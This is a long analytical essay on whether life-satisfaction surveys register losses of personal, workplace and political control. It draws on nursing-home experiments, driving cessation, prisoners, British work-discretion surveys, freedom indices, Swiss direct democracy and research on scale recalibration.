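The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that nursing-home residents decline partly because they have almost nothing left to decide. They tested this idea in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). They picked two floors with similar residents in a Connecticut home and randomly chose which treatment each floor would get.

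The home's administrator then called a meeting on each floor. On the fourth floor, the administrator told residents that they were responsible for themselves and could decide how to arrange their rooms and where to see visitors. They could choose a plant to look after and pick which of two nights to watch a film. On the second floor, the administrator said it was the staff's job to make residents happy. These residents got a plant too, but the nurses watered it, and the staff chose their film night.

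Three weeks later, 48% of the fourth-floor residents said they felt happier, compared with 25% on the second floor. Nurses thought that 93% of the fourth-floor group had improved, compared with 21% of the second-floor group. But the two groups' answers to questions about control didn't clearly differ, and about a fifth of residents said they didn't understand what "control" meant. A survey that asked only about control would have missed the improvement that nurses saw on the fourth floor.

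The experiment had only 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51%, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*. The researchers also randomised floors rather than people, so they were comparing one floor with another. A new nurse on the fourth floor or a bout of flu on the second could have produced the same result.

Rodin and Langer followed up after 18 months and published the results in 1977. Of the 47 fourth-floor residents, 7 had died (15%), compared with 13 of the 44 on the second floor (30%). This difference doesn't prove that plants and small decisions helped people live longer, although Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010) presents it as proof. Rodin and Langer had overstated its statistical significance and published a correction in 1978. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.09, and even that assumes residents were randomly assigned individually,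 which they were not.

In a later experiment, *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, 14 residents heard a similar talk and got real opportunities to make choices, while another 14 heard about the home's commitment to caring for them. These groups were too small to settle whether the original result was real.

### Visits that stopped

Unlike Langer and Rodin's study, an experiment published by the psychologist Richard Schulz in 1976 ended up taking control away from people. Schulz randomly divided 40 residents of a retirement home into four groups of ten. For two months, college students visited three of the groups. One group decided when the students came and how long they stayed. Another had no say but knew the times in advance. A third could neither choose nor predict the times, and the fourth had no visits. Schulz matched the number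 and length of visits so that the three visited groups differed only in control and predictability.

The residents who chose their visits did better on measures of health, mood and activity than those who had unpredictable visits or none. Residents who only knew the visit times in advance benefited about as much, so predictability seems to have mattered more than choice.

Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on the residents two to three and a half years after the study ended and the visits stopped, and published the results in 1978. Staff ratings of health and "zest for life" had dropped sharply in the two groups that had done well, while the other two groups stayed about the same. Losing company doesn't easily explain the drop, because the residents with unpredictable visits lost their visitors too.

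The residents noticed this loss and didn't choose it. If the result is right, having control for a while and then losing it may be worse than never having had it. Frederick and Loewenstein's model can explain such a drop, because the visits would have raised the residents' adaptation level. But in that model the disappointment should fade, and these residents were still doing badly years later.

Each group had at most ten people, so two or three who happened to fall ill could have changed the results. The study is also weak evidence about control, because residents who knew the visiting times but did not control them declined as well. It would be hard to justify repeating the study, since it may have harmed participants.

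Schulz and Hanusa suggested that Langer and Rodin's residents kept their gains because they had come to see themselves as capable, whereas the residents in their own study had depended on a visitor. This explanation would fit both results, but neither experiment tested it.

### Giving up driving

Older people who stop driving lose control over something they do nearly every day. They notice the loss and usually expect it, since many start by avoiding night driving and motorways. It is less clear whether they choose it. A woman who hands over her keys after a bad eye test has decided to stop driving, even though she didn't want to.

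In data pooled from five studies, the odds of depressive symptoms were about 1.9 times as high among older people who had stopped driving as among those who hadn't. Illness could explain the difference, because failing eyesight or a stroke can make someone both depressed and unable to drive. Studies that follow people over time deal with this problem better. Marottoli, de Leon and colleagues (1997) found in *Driving Cessation and Increased Depressive Symptoms* that symptoms rose after people in New Haven, Connecticut, stopped driving.

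Windsor, Anstey and colleagues (2007), in *The Role of Perceived Control in Explaining Depressive Symptoms*, looked at whether older people become more depressed after they stop driving because they feel less in control. They followed 700 Australian drivers aged 70 or over from 1992 to 1994. The 53 who stopped driving in that time became more depressed, and a fall in their sense of control explained part of the increase. This is some of the most direct evidence that people mind losing control itself, though 53 is a small group.

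A 2001 American study by Stephanie Fonda, Robert Wallace and Regula Herzog supports the same conclusion. They reported that people who stopped driving were no better off if they had a husband or wife who could drive them. If people missed only the transport, having a spouse who could drive them should have helped.

None of this shows whether people get used to not driving. The researchers interviewed people two or three years apart, so someone who had stopped a month before the second interview counted the same as someone who had stopped two years before. One hint that the effect lasts comes from a study that followed 1,772 older drivers for three years. After the researchers allowed for health, age and marriage, people who had given up driving before the study began were more depressed than those who still drove. But they may have been more depressed even before they stopped driving.

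### Long prison sentences

A prisoner can't decide when to eat, whom to live with or when to turn off the light. She notices the loss on the first day, and although she didn't choose it, she has usually expected it since her trial. If people could never adapt to losing control, long-term prisoners should be miserable throughout their sentences.

Most of the evidence suggests that prisoners don't stay as distressed as they are at first. Edward Zamble and Frank Porporino interviewed 133 men soon after they entered Canadian prisons and again over the next year and a half. Many were depressed or anxious at first, but their mood improved. Zamble later followed 25 men with long sentences for about seven years and found that they came to have fewer bad moods and fewer stress-related illnesses.

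In England and Wales, Ben Crewe, Susie Hulley and Serena Wright interviewed 147 people who had received life sentences of at least 15 years when they were young. Those many years into their sentences found the problems of prison life less severe than those who had just begun did. Many had stopped fighting the sentence and put their effort into things they could still control, such as studying, exercising or keeping a tidy cell.

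This could mean that they had stopped minding the loss, or that they had won back some control. Prisoners often move to quieter wings and better jobs as the years pass, and they learn how to get things done. The studies also began at a bad moment, just after arrest, trial and conviction, and nobody had asked the prisoners how they felt before that. A man who feels better in his second year than in his first week may still feel far worse than he did at home.

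So prisoners do adapt, probably a good deal, but we can't tell how close they come to their old level of well-being.

### Three decades of losing discretion at work

Since 1992 the British Skills and Employment Surveys have asked employees how much influence they have over how hard they work, what tasks they do, how they do them and what quality standards they work to. In *What is Happening to Participation at Work?*, Gallie, Felstead and colleagues average the four answers and count people as having high discretion if the average rounds to "a great deal". Someone who answers "a great deal" three times and "a fair amount" once would qualify.

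The share of employees with high discretion fell from 62% in 1992 to 44% in 2012 and 34% in 2024. Gallie, writing for IPA, a British organisation that promotes employee involvement, says the fall came in two stages, from 1992 to 2001 and from 2012 to 2024. The 2024 figure is a little less certain than the earlier ones because only 32% of the people selected took part, compared with 49% in 2012.

Few employees can have chosen to lose discretion over their work, and the loss was too gradual for most to see it coming. They did report having little influence, but the surveys had no question about whether they had less than before. A worker who started in 2015 had also never had the discretion her predecessors had in 1992.

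The table shows this alongside the other changes. The satisfaction figures come from household panel surveys that Shah and Tomlinson analysed in *Work experiences* (2021). All the other figures come from repeated surveys of new samples.

| British employees who | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| have high discretion over their tasks | 62% (1992) | 34% (2024) |
| would have a say in decisions that change their job | 51% (1992) | 42% (2017) |
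| are mostly or completely satisfied with their job | 59% (average, 1991 to 2011) | 54% (average, 2010 to 2019) |
| strongly agree that their job requires very hard work | 30% (1992) | 46% (2017) |
| are proud of the organisation they work for | 77% (1992) | 86% (2017) |
| say their job is helpful to others | 67% (1989) | 79% (2015) |

Discretion almost halved and satisfaction fell by only five points, but this could have happened without anyone adapting. In 2024, 64.4% of employees with high discretion were very or completely satisfied with their jobs, compared with 46.0% of the rest. If discretion caused that whole gap, moving 28% of employees from one group to the other would lower overall satisfaction by about 5 points (0.28 × 18.4).

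A fall of five points is therefore about what we would expect if people didn't adapt at all. The match is partly luck, because the two surveys define satisfaction differently and cover different years. Still, the calculation shows that a small fall is weak evidence of adaptation, because even a very large loss of discretion should barely change average satisfaction when so much else affects how people feel about their jobs.

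The timing suggests that other things drove most of the change in job satisfaction. Green, Felstead and colleagues report in *Job-related Well-being in Britain* that job satisfaction and discretion both fell in the 1990s, but satisfaction returned to its old level in the early 2000s while discretion stayed low. That does look like adaptation. In Shah and Tomlinson's data, however, satisfaction was broadly stable until the financial crisis, then dropped from 59% to 52% while discretion hardly changed. Satisfaction partly recovered afterwards, as discretion began to fall again.

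Other parts of working life got better, which may have offset some of the loss. People felt more useful and prouder of their employers. The share of men who thought their work put their health or safety at risk fell from 38% in 2001 to 21% in 2024, according to *Who’s thriving, who’s struggling and who’s stuck at the kitchen table*, an overview from WISERD, the Welsh research institute that publishes the survey. The Health Foundation's *Trends in the number of negative job aspects that people experience* combines low satisfaction with several other problems, and finds that British jobs improved slightly on this measure between 2010/11 and 2018/19.

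### Those who lost the most say

The averages combine very different trends for low and high earners. Among the lowest-paid quarter of employees, the share who would have a say in a decision that changed their job fell from 44% in 1992 to 27% in 2017. Among the highest-paid quarter, it fell only from 59% to 58%. Satisfaction also fell most among the lowest-paid, from over 70% in the early 1990s to 57% in 2018–19. Shah and Tomlinson calculate that changes in who does these jobs explain only about 4 percentage points of that drop.

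This is the best sign in the British data that people feel a slow loss of control and keep feeling it. It isn't proof, because low-paid work also became more tense over the same period. Shah and Tomlinson also suggest that as unemployment became less of a threat, low earners may have felt less grateful to have a job. But Green, Felstead and colleagues find in their models of workers' moods that decreased choice lowers well-being.

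People's expectations seem to have changed more than their wishes. Among employees with no say in decisions about their job, the share who thought they should have more say fell from 66% in 2006 to 48% in 2017. In hospitality it fell from 46% to 17%. But over the same years, the share of all employees who said they would like more influence over how they work rose from 34% to 38%, and among the lowest-paid it rose from 35% to 42%.

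A waiter may stop thinking that his manager owes him a say in the rota but still want one, much like the prisoner whose standards have dropped but who would still prefer a bigger cell. People may also protect themselves by caring less about work. *CIPD Good Work Index 2024* (2024), the law firm Blake Morgan's summary of a survey by the professional body for human resources, reports that 47% of respondents say a job is just about the money, up from 36% in 2019. Rising living costs could also explain the increase.

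Most of these figures come from surveys that question different people each time. *The growth and collapse of autonomy at work* (Mujcic and Oswald, 2025) followed the same workers in Australia, Britain and Germany. Workers' sense of autonomy rose until about age 40 and then declined for the rest of their careers. The total swing in Australia was about 0.6 points on a 7-point scale, or half a standard deviation. The share of workers with managerial titles or duties rose and fell in the same way, so people seem to have judged their loss of autonomy correctly.

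Mujcic and Oswald point out that many measures of well-being follow the opposite pattern to autonomy at work, reaching their lowest point in midlife and then rising. People in their fifties are losing autonomy at work while, on many measures, they grow happier. We can't tell from the two curves alone whether they have adapted to the loss, or whether it hurts but children leaving home, a paid-off mortgage or lower ambitions make up for it.

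### Is autonomy something people can't do without?

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, gives a reason to doubt that people fully adapt to losing control. According to the theory, everyone has three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence and close relationships. People suffer when a need goes unmet, even if they don't want the thing they lack. On this view, someone can get used to a smaller car but not to having no autonomy. Even if she stops asking for it, she will do worse without it, just as she would without vitamin C.

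In 2015 Beiwen Chen and colleagues tested part of this claim with about 1,000 people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. People whose need for autonomy was satisfied had higher well-being, and the link was about equally strong whether or not they said they valued autonomy. If that is right, low expectations don't protect the hospitality workers who no longer think they should have a say. But the study compared different people at one time, and being happy may make people feel more autonomous.

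The theory fits the lower satisfaction of employees with little discretion and the research on driving. It can also explain harm that satisfaction scores would miss. Gallie and colleagues cite evidence that, among people with intense jobs, those with little control have on average a 30% higher risk of heart disease. The theory fits Schulz's experiment less well, because residents who only knew when their visitors would come did as well as those who decided when.

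Prison is the hardest case for Deci and Ryan's theory. They could reply that prisoners feel better because they find some autonomy inside, and the English interviews partly support that. But if researchers assume that any contented prisoner must have found autonomy, nothing could count against the theory. To test it, they would have to measure autonomy separately from contentment and check whether prisoners who gained none stayed unhappy.

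"Autonomy" in this theory means acting willingly, for reasons one accepts, which is different from agency. A patient who gladly follows her doctor's orders is autonomous in this sense even though the doctor makes the decisions. The theory therefore predicts lasting harm when people feel controlled, but it predicts much less about people who have lost their agency and don't feel controlled.

### Losses people see and losses they don't

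A sudden loss of control that people notice usually hurts, and a survey taken soon afterwards should detect this. It is less certain whether the pain lasts. Prisoners seem to recover from much of their initial drop in mood, while former drivers and the residents Schulz studied may not have recovered. People probably adapt partly over a year or two, with more of the harm remaining if they still want the control back, as the long-term unemployed still want work. This judgement is based on small studies, few of which measured people before the loss.

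The British evidence doesn't establish that people adapt to slow losses of control, and it gives some reason to think that low earners haven't. It also suggests that general satisfaction questions are a poor way to find out. Direct questions about influence showed a fall of 28 percentage points, while the corresponding change in satisfaction was so small that the effects of a recession could hide it.

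Losses of control that people don't notice at all are harder to study, but laboratory experiments offer some evidence. In the early 1970s, David Glass and Jerome Singer exposed people to bursts of loud noise and gave some of them a button to stop it. Hardly anyone pressed it, so both groups heard the same noise, but those with the button did better on the tasks that followed. Perlmuter and Monty reviewed such research and concluded that the mere illusion of control improves performance in a variety of situations. If the benefit comes mostly from the belief, taking away real control while leaving the belief should change little. However, these were short experiments that measured performance, not life satisfaction.

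Such illusions may be hard to keep up outside the laboratory, because employees aren't easily fooled by a show of consultation. In 2024, 74% of British employees said their managers held meetings where staff could give their views, but only 28% thought they had much influence over decisions affecting their work. Employees may be less likely to recognise control by software. In 2017 only 6% said that a "machine or assembly line" determined how hard they worked, and Shah and Tomlinson suspect that people whose pace depends on software don't think the phrase applies to them.

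## Do national surveys register lost political freedom?

National surveys have registered some losses of political freedom, but mostly losses that came with poverty or danger. In countries where governments weakened the courts, the press and elections over a decade, life satisfaction has sometimes risen. Direct questions about freedom are only a little better at detecting these losses, partly because people can feel free in their daily lives even if they can't vote their government out.

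### Two questions about freedom

Gallup (2013) asked people whether they were satisfied or dissatisfied, in their own country, with "your freedom to choose what you do with your life". The question doesn't mention politics. A baker who can change jobs and marry whom she likes may say she is satisfied, even if journalists in her country are afraid to criticise the president. A graduate who can vote and protest but can't afford to leave his parents' flat may say he is dissatisfied.

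The World Values Survey, which academics run in dozens of countries every few years, has a question that is closer to agency, though it still measures only how much control people feel they have. It contrasts people who feel they have free choice and control with people who feel that what they do "has no real effect on what happens to them". Respondents then rate their own choice and control from 1 ("no choice at all") to 10 ("a great deal of choice"). IHSN's *How much freedom of choice and control over own life* gives the answers of 88,117 people in the survey's sixth wave, from the early 2010s. About 64% chose 7 or higher and 11% chose 4 or lower.

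The World Happiness Report uses the Gallup question as one of six variables that together account for more than three-quarters of the variation in ladder scores across countries and years, but freedom's share is hard to separate. The World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings* includes a 2015 analysis of 164 countries by Ed Diener and Louis Tay, in which the correlation between felt freedom and average happiness was 0.53. It fell to 0.29 once they controlled for household income.

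Even a large fall in felt freedom would barely change a country's ladder score. In the World Database of Happiness entry *Study Helliwell et al. (2018)*, a country where everyone was satisfied with their freedom would score 1.2 points higher than one where nobody was, holding income, health, democratic quality and several other things constant. If the relationship is causal, a fall of 16 percentage points in the share of people satisfied with their freedom would lower the ladder score by about 0.2 points. The margin of error on the change between two polls of 1,000 people each is also nearly 0.2 points, assuming a typical spread of answers.

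### Feeling free and living in a free country

Freedom House, an American organisation, has experts score each country's political rights and civil liberties out of 100. According to its press release *NEW REPORT* (2026), global freedom declined in 2025 for the 20th year in a row, worsening in 54 countries and improving in 35. Countries rated Free now hold 21% of the world's people, down from 46% two decades ago. Most of that drop came when Freedom House downgraded India to Partly Free in 2021. Its *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) also notes that 76 of the 87 countries rated Free in 2005 have kept that rating.

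People's own answers have moved in the opposite direction from expert scores. Gallup's *People Worldwide More Satisfied With Their Freedom in Life* (2026) reports that in the median country, the share of people satisfied with their freedom rose from 71% in 2006 to 82% in 2025. The share exceeds 90% in Cambodia, Vietnam, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, where expert scores are very low. In Greece, which experts rate highly, it is 48%. Serbia's share rose by 38 percentage points, although the country lost its Free rating in 2019.

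Experts and the public agree about some countries. Between 2005 and 2013, the share of people satisfied with their freedom ranged from 28% in Cuba to 95% in Norway, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings*. That share has fallen by 16 points in the United States since 2006. The country's expert score also fell, by 3 points in 2025 alone, the sharpest drop in any country rated Free, according to humanrightsdefenders.blog's *Freedom House report* (2026).

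Money probably explains part of the mismatch, since Gallup found that people who are coping on their household income tend to feel freer. People may also judge their freedom by what they are used to. The largest gains were in formerly communist countries, and several of the steepest falls were in old democracies such as France and Britain. This fits Helson's idea of an adaptation level, but the scale could produce some of the same pattern, because a country where 90% are satisfied has much more room to fall than to rise.

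Fear is another possible reason. Gallup's *Global Confidence in Institutions* (2026) found that a median of 62% of people in autocracies say they have confidence in their national government, compared with 47% in liberal democracies. But only 47% of people in autocracies consider their elections honest, and people who were simply afraid to criticise should praise elections too. Gallup therefore suggests that many people genuinely approve of autocratic governments. That is plausible, though doubting an election may feel safer than criticising the government by name. In some countries the questions are too sensitive to ask, so the figures leave out some of the places where fear is probably greatest.

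### Has more freedom made people happier?

The best-known case that freedom raises happiness is *Development, Freedom, and Rising Happiness*, a 2008 article by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart and his colleagues. Using surveys from 1981 to 2007, they found that happiness had risen in 45 of the 52 countries with enough data. They argued that economic development, democracy and greater tolerance had given people more sense of free choice, which made them happier. If they are right, societies, like individuals, have no fixed set point for happiness.

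The evidence that freedom contributed to the rise in happiness is weaker than the evidence for the rise itself. Inglehart and his colleagues measured free choice with the World Values Survey question, so they were comparing one self-rating with another, and a cheerful person may give high answers to both. Happiness may also help sustain democracy, and Inglehart and Ponarin accept in *Happiness and Democracy, 1972-2008* that the influence seems to run both ways. Even if gaining freedom makes people happier, losing it might not make them unhappier by the same amount.

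### Direct democracy in Switzerland

Comparing regions of one country avoids many of the differences between nations. Switzerland's 26 cantons share a federal government, but some make it much easier than others for citizens to propose laws or force a referendum. In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, Frey and Stutzer (2000) scored each canton's direct democracy from 1 to 6, based partly on how many signatures citizens must collect and how quickly, and compared these scores with the life satisfaction of more than 6,000 residents in 1992.

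Each extra point on the direct democracy index raised the share of people who were "completely satisfied" with their lives by 2.8 percentage points. That amounts to an 11-point difference between Geneva, which had the weakest direct democracy (1.75), and Basel-Landschaft, which had the strongest (5.69). By comparison, unemployment lowered the share by 21 points.

Foreign residents live under the same cantonal laws as Swiss citizens but generally can't vote on them. If people value having a say, and not only the laws that result, direct democracy should raise well-being more among citizens than among foreigners. The effect was 3.4 points for citizens and 1.0 for foreigners, and Frey and Stutzer concluded that about two-thirds of the benefit came from the right to take part. But when they tested the difference between the two groups, it wasn't statistically significant even at the 10% level.

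Later researchers mostly failed to reproduce the main result. German-speaking cantons tend to have stronger direct democracy, and German-speaking Swiss also tend to be more satisfied with their lives. Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues (2008), in *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*, used Swiss panel data and found no robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction, either after controlling for language or within language groups. Frey and Stutzer's result had survived a control for each canton's main language, so the choice of data and method matters.

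*Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?* (Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter, 2011) analysed answers that 5,565 people gave in 2006. The correlation between a canton's direct-democracy score and its share of German speakers was 0.82, so their effects are very hard to separate with only 26 cantons. None of the paper's 12 models with further cantonal controls showed a substantial positive effect of direct democracy on life satisfaction.

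People in Swiss cantons that voted more often were probably more satisfied with how Swiss democracy works. The difference between one ballot a year and twelve was about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a 0 to 10 scale. But in the study's model, a half-point change in satisfaction with democracy would change life satisfaction by only 0.04 points. A survey that measured only life satisfaction would miss nearly all of this difference.

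Evidence from the United States gives more support to the original claim. In *Direct Democracy and Subjective Well-Being*, Radcliff and Shufeldt found higher life satisfaction in states that make more use of ballot initiatives, although the link depended on people's income. As with the cantons, the states may differ in other ways that affect satisfaction.

The Swiss evidence gives little reason to think that direct democracy makes people much more satisfied with their lives. It is less informative about the effects of losing political power, because the cantons' rules had changed little for decades and most people in Geneva had never had the rights that people in Basel-Landschaft had.

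### Sudden and slow losses

Afghanistan and Hong Kong lost freedoms suddenly, while Hungary and Turkey lost them over a decade or so. The table gives average ladder scores from the Gallup World Poll, rounded to one decimal place. A dash means there is no score for that year.

| Year | Afghanistan | Hong Kong | Hungary | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| 2012 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
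| 2014 | 3.1 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| 2016 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 2017 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| 2019 | 2.4 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 2020 | – | 5.3 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 2021 | 2.4 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| 2022 | 1.3 | – | 5.9 | 5.1 |

The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, and by 2022 Afghanistan's score had almost halved. But foreign aid, which had paid for most public spending, largely stopped, and the economy shrank by about a fifth in 2021. Afghans lost income and freedom at the same time, so the score can't show how much each loss mattered. The score had already halved between 2010 and 2019, when the country had elections and a worsening war. Particle.news' *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026) ranks Afghanistan last of 147 countries, with an average of 1.446 for 2023 to 2025. That average is the same as the score for 2023 alone, so it probably rests on a single survey.

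In Hong Kong, Beijing imposed a national security law in June 2020, and the authorities later jailed many opposition politicians. The ladder score fell by 0.4 points that year, but the pandemic had also begun. The average for 2022 to 2024 was back to 5.5, about where it had been a decade earlier. People may have adapted, or they may have become more careful about what they told interviewers. More than 100,000 people also moved to Britain, and those who minded the change most were probably among the most likely to leave.

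Hungary's life evaluation score rose by more than a point in the decade after Viktor Orbán returned to power in 2010, while his government tightened its hold on the courts and the media. The country lost its Free rating in 2019. Over that decade unemployment fell from about 11% to under 4%, which could easily have hidden some discontent. Romania, which kept its Free rating, had a similar gain, from 4.9 to 6.1 between 2010 and 2019. If the erosion of Hungary's institutions made people less satisfied, the effect was too small to see next to the recovery across the region. Serbia fits the same pattern, since Newswav's *Which country is the happiest in the world* lists it among the countries with the largest gains in life evaluation since 2006–2010.

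Turkey's score is harder to interpret. It was about the same in 2017 as in 2010, despite a failed coup, mass arrests and a referendum that greatly strengthened the president. It then fell by 1.2 points in four years as the currency lost much of its value. Economic trouble seems to explain the fall better than lost political freedom does, but the score rose again in 2022, when inflation was above 70%.

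Four places are too few to tell whether sudden losses hurt more than slow ones, especially since the only dramatic fall came with an economic collapse. But Hungary and Serbia show that a country's ladder score can climb for a decade while its democracy weakens.

### Getting used to crime and corruption

In *Adaptation amidst Prosperity and Adversity* (2011), the economist Carol Graham drew on surveys from Latin America, Afghanistan and elsewhere to argue that people adapt to bad institutions much as they adapt to other hardships. Victims of crime and corruption were less happy than other people, but the difference was smaller where crime and corruption were common. Political freedom also seemed to matter less to the happiness of people who had never come to expect it.

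Graham cites a 2009 survey of about 2,000 Afghans, who reported being about as happy as Latin Americans even though they were living through a war. But they rated themselves lower on the ladder, so they seem to have known that their lives could be much better. Graham thinks this kind of adaptation helps individuals but may lead societies to put up with bad government for longer.

The gap between victims and others can be smaller where crime is common even if victims don't adapt. Suppose robbery victims in a safe city rate their lives at 6 and everyone else at 7, while in a dangerous city victims are at 5.5 and everyone else at 5.8. The gap is smaller in the dangerous city because people who haven't been robbed are afraid too. Victims may also feel less ashamed or singled out if their neighbours have been robbed too. Graham's comparisons can't show whether victims adapt, because they mostly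 don't follow the same people over time.

### Before the 2011 uprisings

Egypt and Tunisia are the strongest counter-examples to the claim that well-being surveys miss political trouble. Gallup counts people as "thriving" if they rate their current lives at 7 or higher on the ladder and expect to reach 8 or higher in five years. The share thriving fell from 29% in 2005 to 11% in 2010 in Egypt, and from 24% in 2008 to 14% in 2010 in Tunisia. GDP per head rose in both countries over those years. Protests began in Tunisia in December 2010, and by mid-February 2011 both presidents had left office.

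Before the uprisings, the surveys showed that most people didn't think life was improving, even though GDP was rising. Fear of answering honestly can't have been overwhelming, since so many people in two police states rated their lives badly.

But the scores couldn't show why people were dissatisfied. Hosni Mubarak had ruled Egypt since 1981 and Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali had ruled Tunisia since 1987, so most people had lacked political power long before their ratings fell. In *Unhappy Development* (2015), Arampatzi, Burger and colleagues linked low life satisfaction in the region's developing countries to poor living standards, a shortage of good jobs, and *wasta*, the use of personal connections to get ahead. Needing *wasta* is partly a loss of agency, because a graduate without connections can't get a job through her own efforts. Her answer to a ladder question can't separate the effect of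 that loss from the effect of her low income.

The scores couldn't predict an uprising either. Turkey's score later fell by 1.2 points, but its government stayed in power, and Gallup didn't publish its comparison of Egypt and Tunisia until February 2011, after the protests had started. An Egyptian official who saw the figures a year earlier would have known that people were unhappy, but not whether they wanted cheaper bread or a fair election.

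## Do steady scores mean steady feelings?

A steady score doesn't guarantee a steady feeling, because people can change what they mean by a 7. Tests on patients have found little sign of this, but surveys in which people recall their past satisfaction suggest the change in meaning could be large during a war or over several decades.

### The same number for a worse life

Suppose we could measure how well the shop worker whose shifts are now set by scheduling software is doing on a scale that never changes. Before the software arrived, she was at 7, where 0 was the worst life she could then imagine and 10 the best. Two years later, she is at 6. But she no longer imagines a life in which she picks her own hours, so the best life she can now imagine is only about 8.6 on the same scale.

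If people place themselves in proportion between the worst and best lives they can imagine, their answer is:

$$R = 10 \times \frac{h - h_{min}}{h_{max} - h_{min}}$$

*h* is the person's state on the fixed yardstick, and the other two terms are the worst and best lives she can imagine. Before the software, her answer was 10 × 7/10 = 7. Afterwards, it is 10 × 6/8.6, or about 7. She would also answer 7 if both ends of her scale had instead dropped by a point, to −1 and 9.

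The top step of the Cantril ladder represents the best possible life "for you", so she is following the instructions when she lowers that step. The standard life satisfaction question doesn't mention possible lives, but she still has to decide what would completely satisfy her.

Many people say their standards have changed. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) asked 1,627 Americans whether their ideas of the best and worst possible life had changed in five years. The best possible life had risen for 42% and fallen for 20%. Only 30% thought that neither idea had changed.

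### Which changes are errors?

Recalibration is easy to confuse with real recovery or a change of priorities. The shop worker might, for example, become more satisfied because she decides that her hours matter less than her evenings with a choir. If she has recovered or changed her priorities, her answer of 7 is correct. It is a measurement error only if she still feels worse and has changed what the number means.

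Health researchers often use the term "response shift" to cover recalibration, changed priorities and changes in how people understand the question. Leah McClimans and colleagues describe a man on chemotherapy who said his illness limited his hobbies "quite a bit", because gardening had become very difficult. Four weeks later he couldn't garden at all, but he had taken up reading and said his illness limited his hobbies "a little". He may have come to enjoy reading just as much, or he may have stopped counting gardening as a hobby.

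A lower standard can also make someone feel better, in which case it is adaptation and not an error. Prati and Senik write the two possibilities like this:

$$\text{Adaptation: } LS = f(h(c, \bar{c})) \qquad \text{Recalibration: } LS = f(h(c), \bar{c})$$

*LS* is the reported score, *c* is the person's circumstances and *c̄* is what she aspires to. The function *h* turns circumstances into a feeling, and *f* turns the feeling into a number. With adaptation, her aspirations affect how she feels, while with recalibration they affect only the number she picks. Both can produce the same scores, so researchers need other information to tell them apart.

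### Do patients grade more generously?

One source of extra information is how people rate lives other than their own. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues reasoned in *Are They Really That Happy?* (2008) that patients who had recalibrated should rate every condition higher. If a woman with lung disease rates life with it higher than healthy people do only because she uses the scale differently, she should also rate insomnia and paralysis higher, and her ranking of the three should match theirs.

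The researchers asked 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither to rate the quality of life in 25 situations, from 0 (no better than death) to 100 (ideal). Patients rated their own disease higher than healthy people did, by roughly 3 points for lung disease and 10 for diabetes, judging from the reported statistics. They also ranked their own disease higher among the 25 situations, but did not do the same for each other's diseases. The three groups' average ratings across all the situations were about the same.

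This is good evidence against a general shift in how patients use the scale, but it doesn't rule out that patients judged only their own disease by a gentler standard. The researchers worked out the order from the ratings, so a gentler standard would also have moved that disease up the order. People sometimes apply a special standard to themselves. Lacey and colleagues cite a study in which older adults rated their health higher when the top of the scale was perfect health for someone their age than when it was perfect health for a 20-year-old. When the question gave no age, they seemed to have their own age in mind.

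A more common method is the "then-test". After an illness or treatment, researchers ask patients to rate how they were beforehand, and compare this with the rating they gave at the time. In 2006 Carolyn Schwartz and colleagues combined 19 studies of response shift. The effects were generally small and went in both directions.

Then-tests depend on memory, and errors in memory can produce the same pattern without any recalibration. The psychologist Michael Ross described students who took a study-skills course that didn't improve their skills. Afterwards they remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, apparently because they assumed the course had worked.

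### Drawing a line instead of picking a number

In 2022 Mark Fabian, a well-being researcher, published an experiment designed to reduce the effect of faulty memory. He asked 278 master's students and 1,050 other Australians to draw a line showing how their life satisfaction had changed over ten years. Separately, they rated their current satisfaction and their satisfaction ten years earlier on a scale from 1 to 10. Both tasks rely on the same memories, so forgetting alone shouldn't make the results disagree.

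About 6% of people drew a substantial rise or fall but gave two identical or nearly identical ratings. Another 7% gave ratings that moved in the opposite direction to their line. Fabian thinks these people may have changed what they meant by the numbers, which he calls scale norming. He acknowledges he can't prove this, because he didn't ask what each number meant to them. Some people may also have drawn carelessly. Everyone gave all their answers in one survey, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of how scales change over ten years.

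Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) interviewed people at length about how they choose their answers, and reached a similarly sceptical view in *Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales*.

### What people remember of their own happiness

In 1959, Americans rated themselves an average of 6.58 on the Cantril ladder. In 1964, interviewers asked a new sample where they had stood five years earlier, and the average was 5.92. Either people misremembered, or they remembered correctly but were now judging by a stricter standard.

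Prati and Senik (2022) treated such gaps as errors of memory. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that they found the same pattern in 18,589 French survey responses, where people remembered being less happy a year earlier than respondents had said at the time. People who were happy when surveyed exaggerated how much their lives had improved, and those who were unhappy exaggerated how much theirs had got worse.

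In their 2026 paper, Prati and Senik interpret most of the gap as recalibration. To estimate the memory error, they asked Americans to recall a rating from two weeks earlier, when their standards would have been nearly the same. People remembered it as 0.12 points lower than it was. Subtracting this from the 1964 gap of 0.66 leaves 0.54 points, which Prati and Senik attribute to a tougher scale.

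Prati and Senik add up these changes from 1959 to 2008 and estimate that the whole scale moved up by 5.6 points and that Americans' satisfaction roughly doubled. If only the top of the scale moved, satisfaction rose about two and a half times. They don't believe either figure, because the method assumes that people never adapt. They think the true change lies between these estimates and the nearly flat reported scores.

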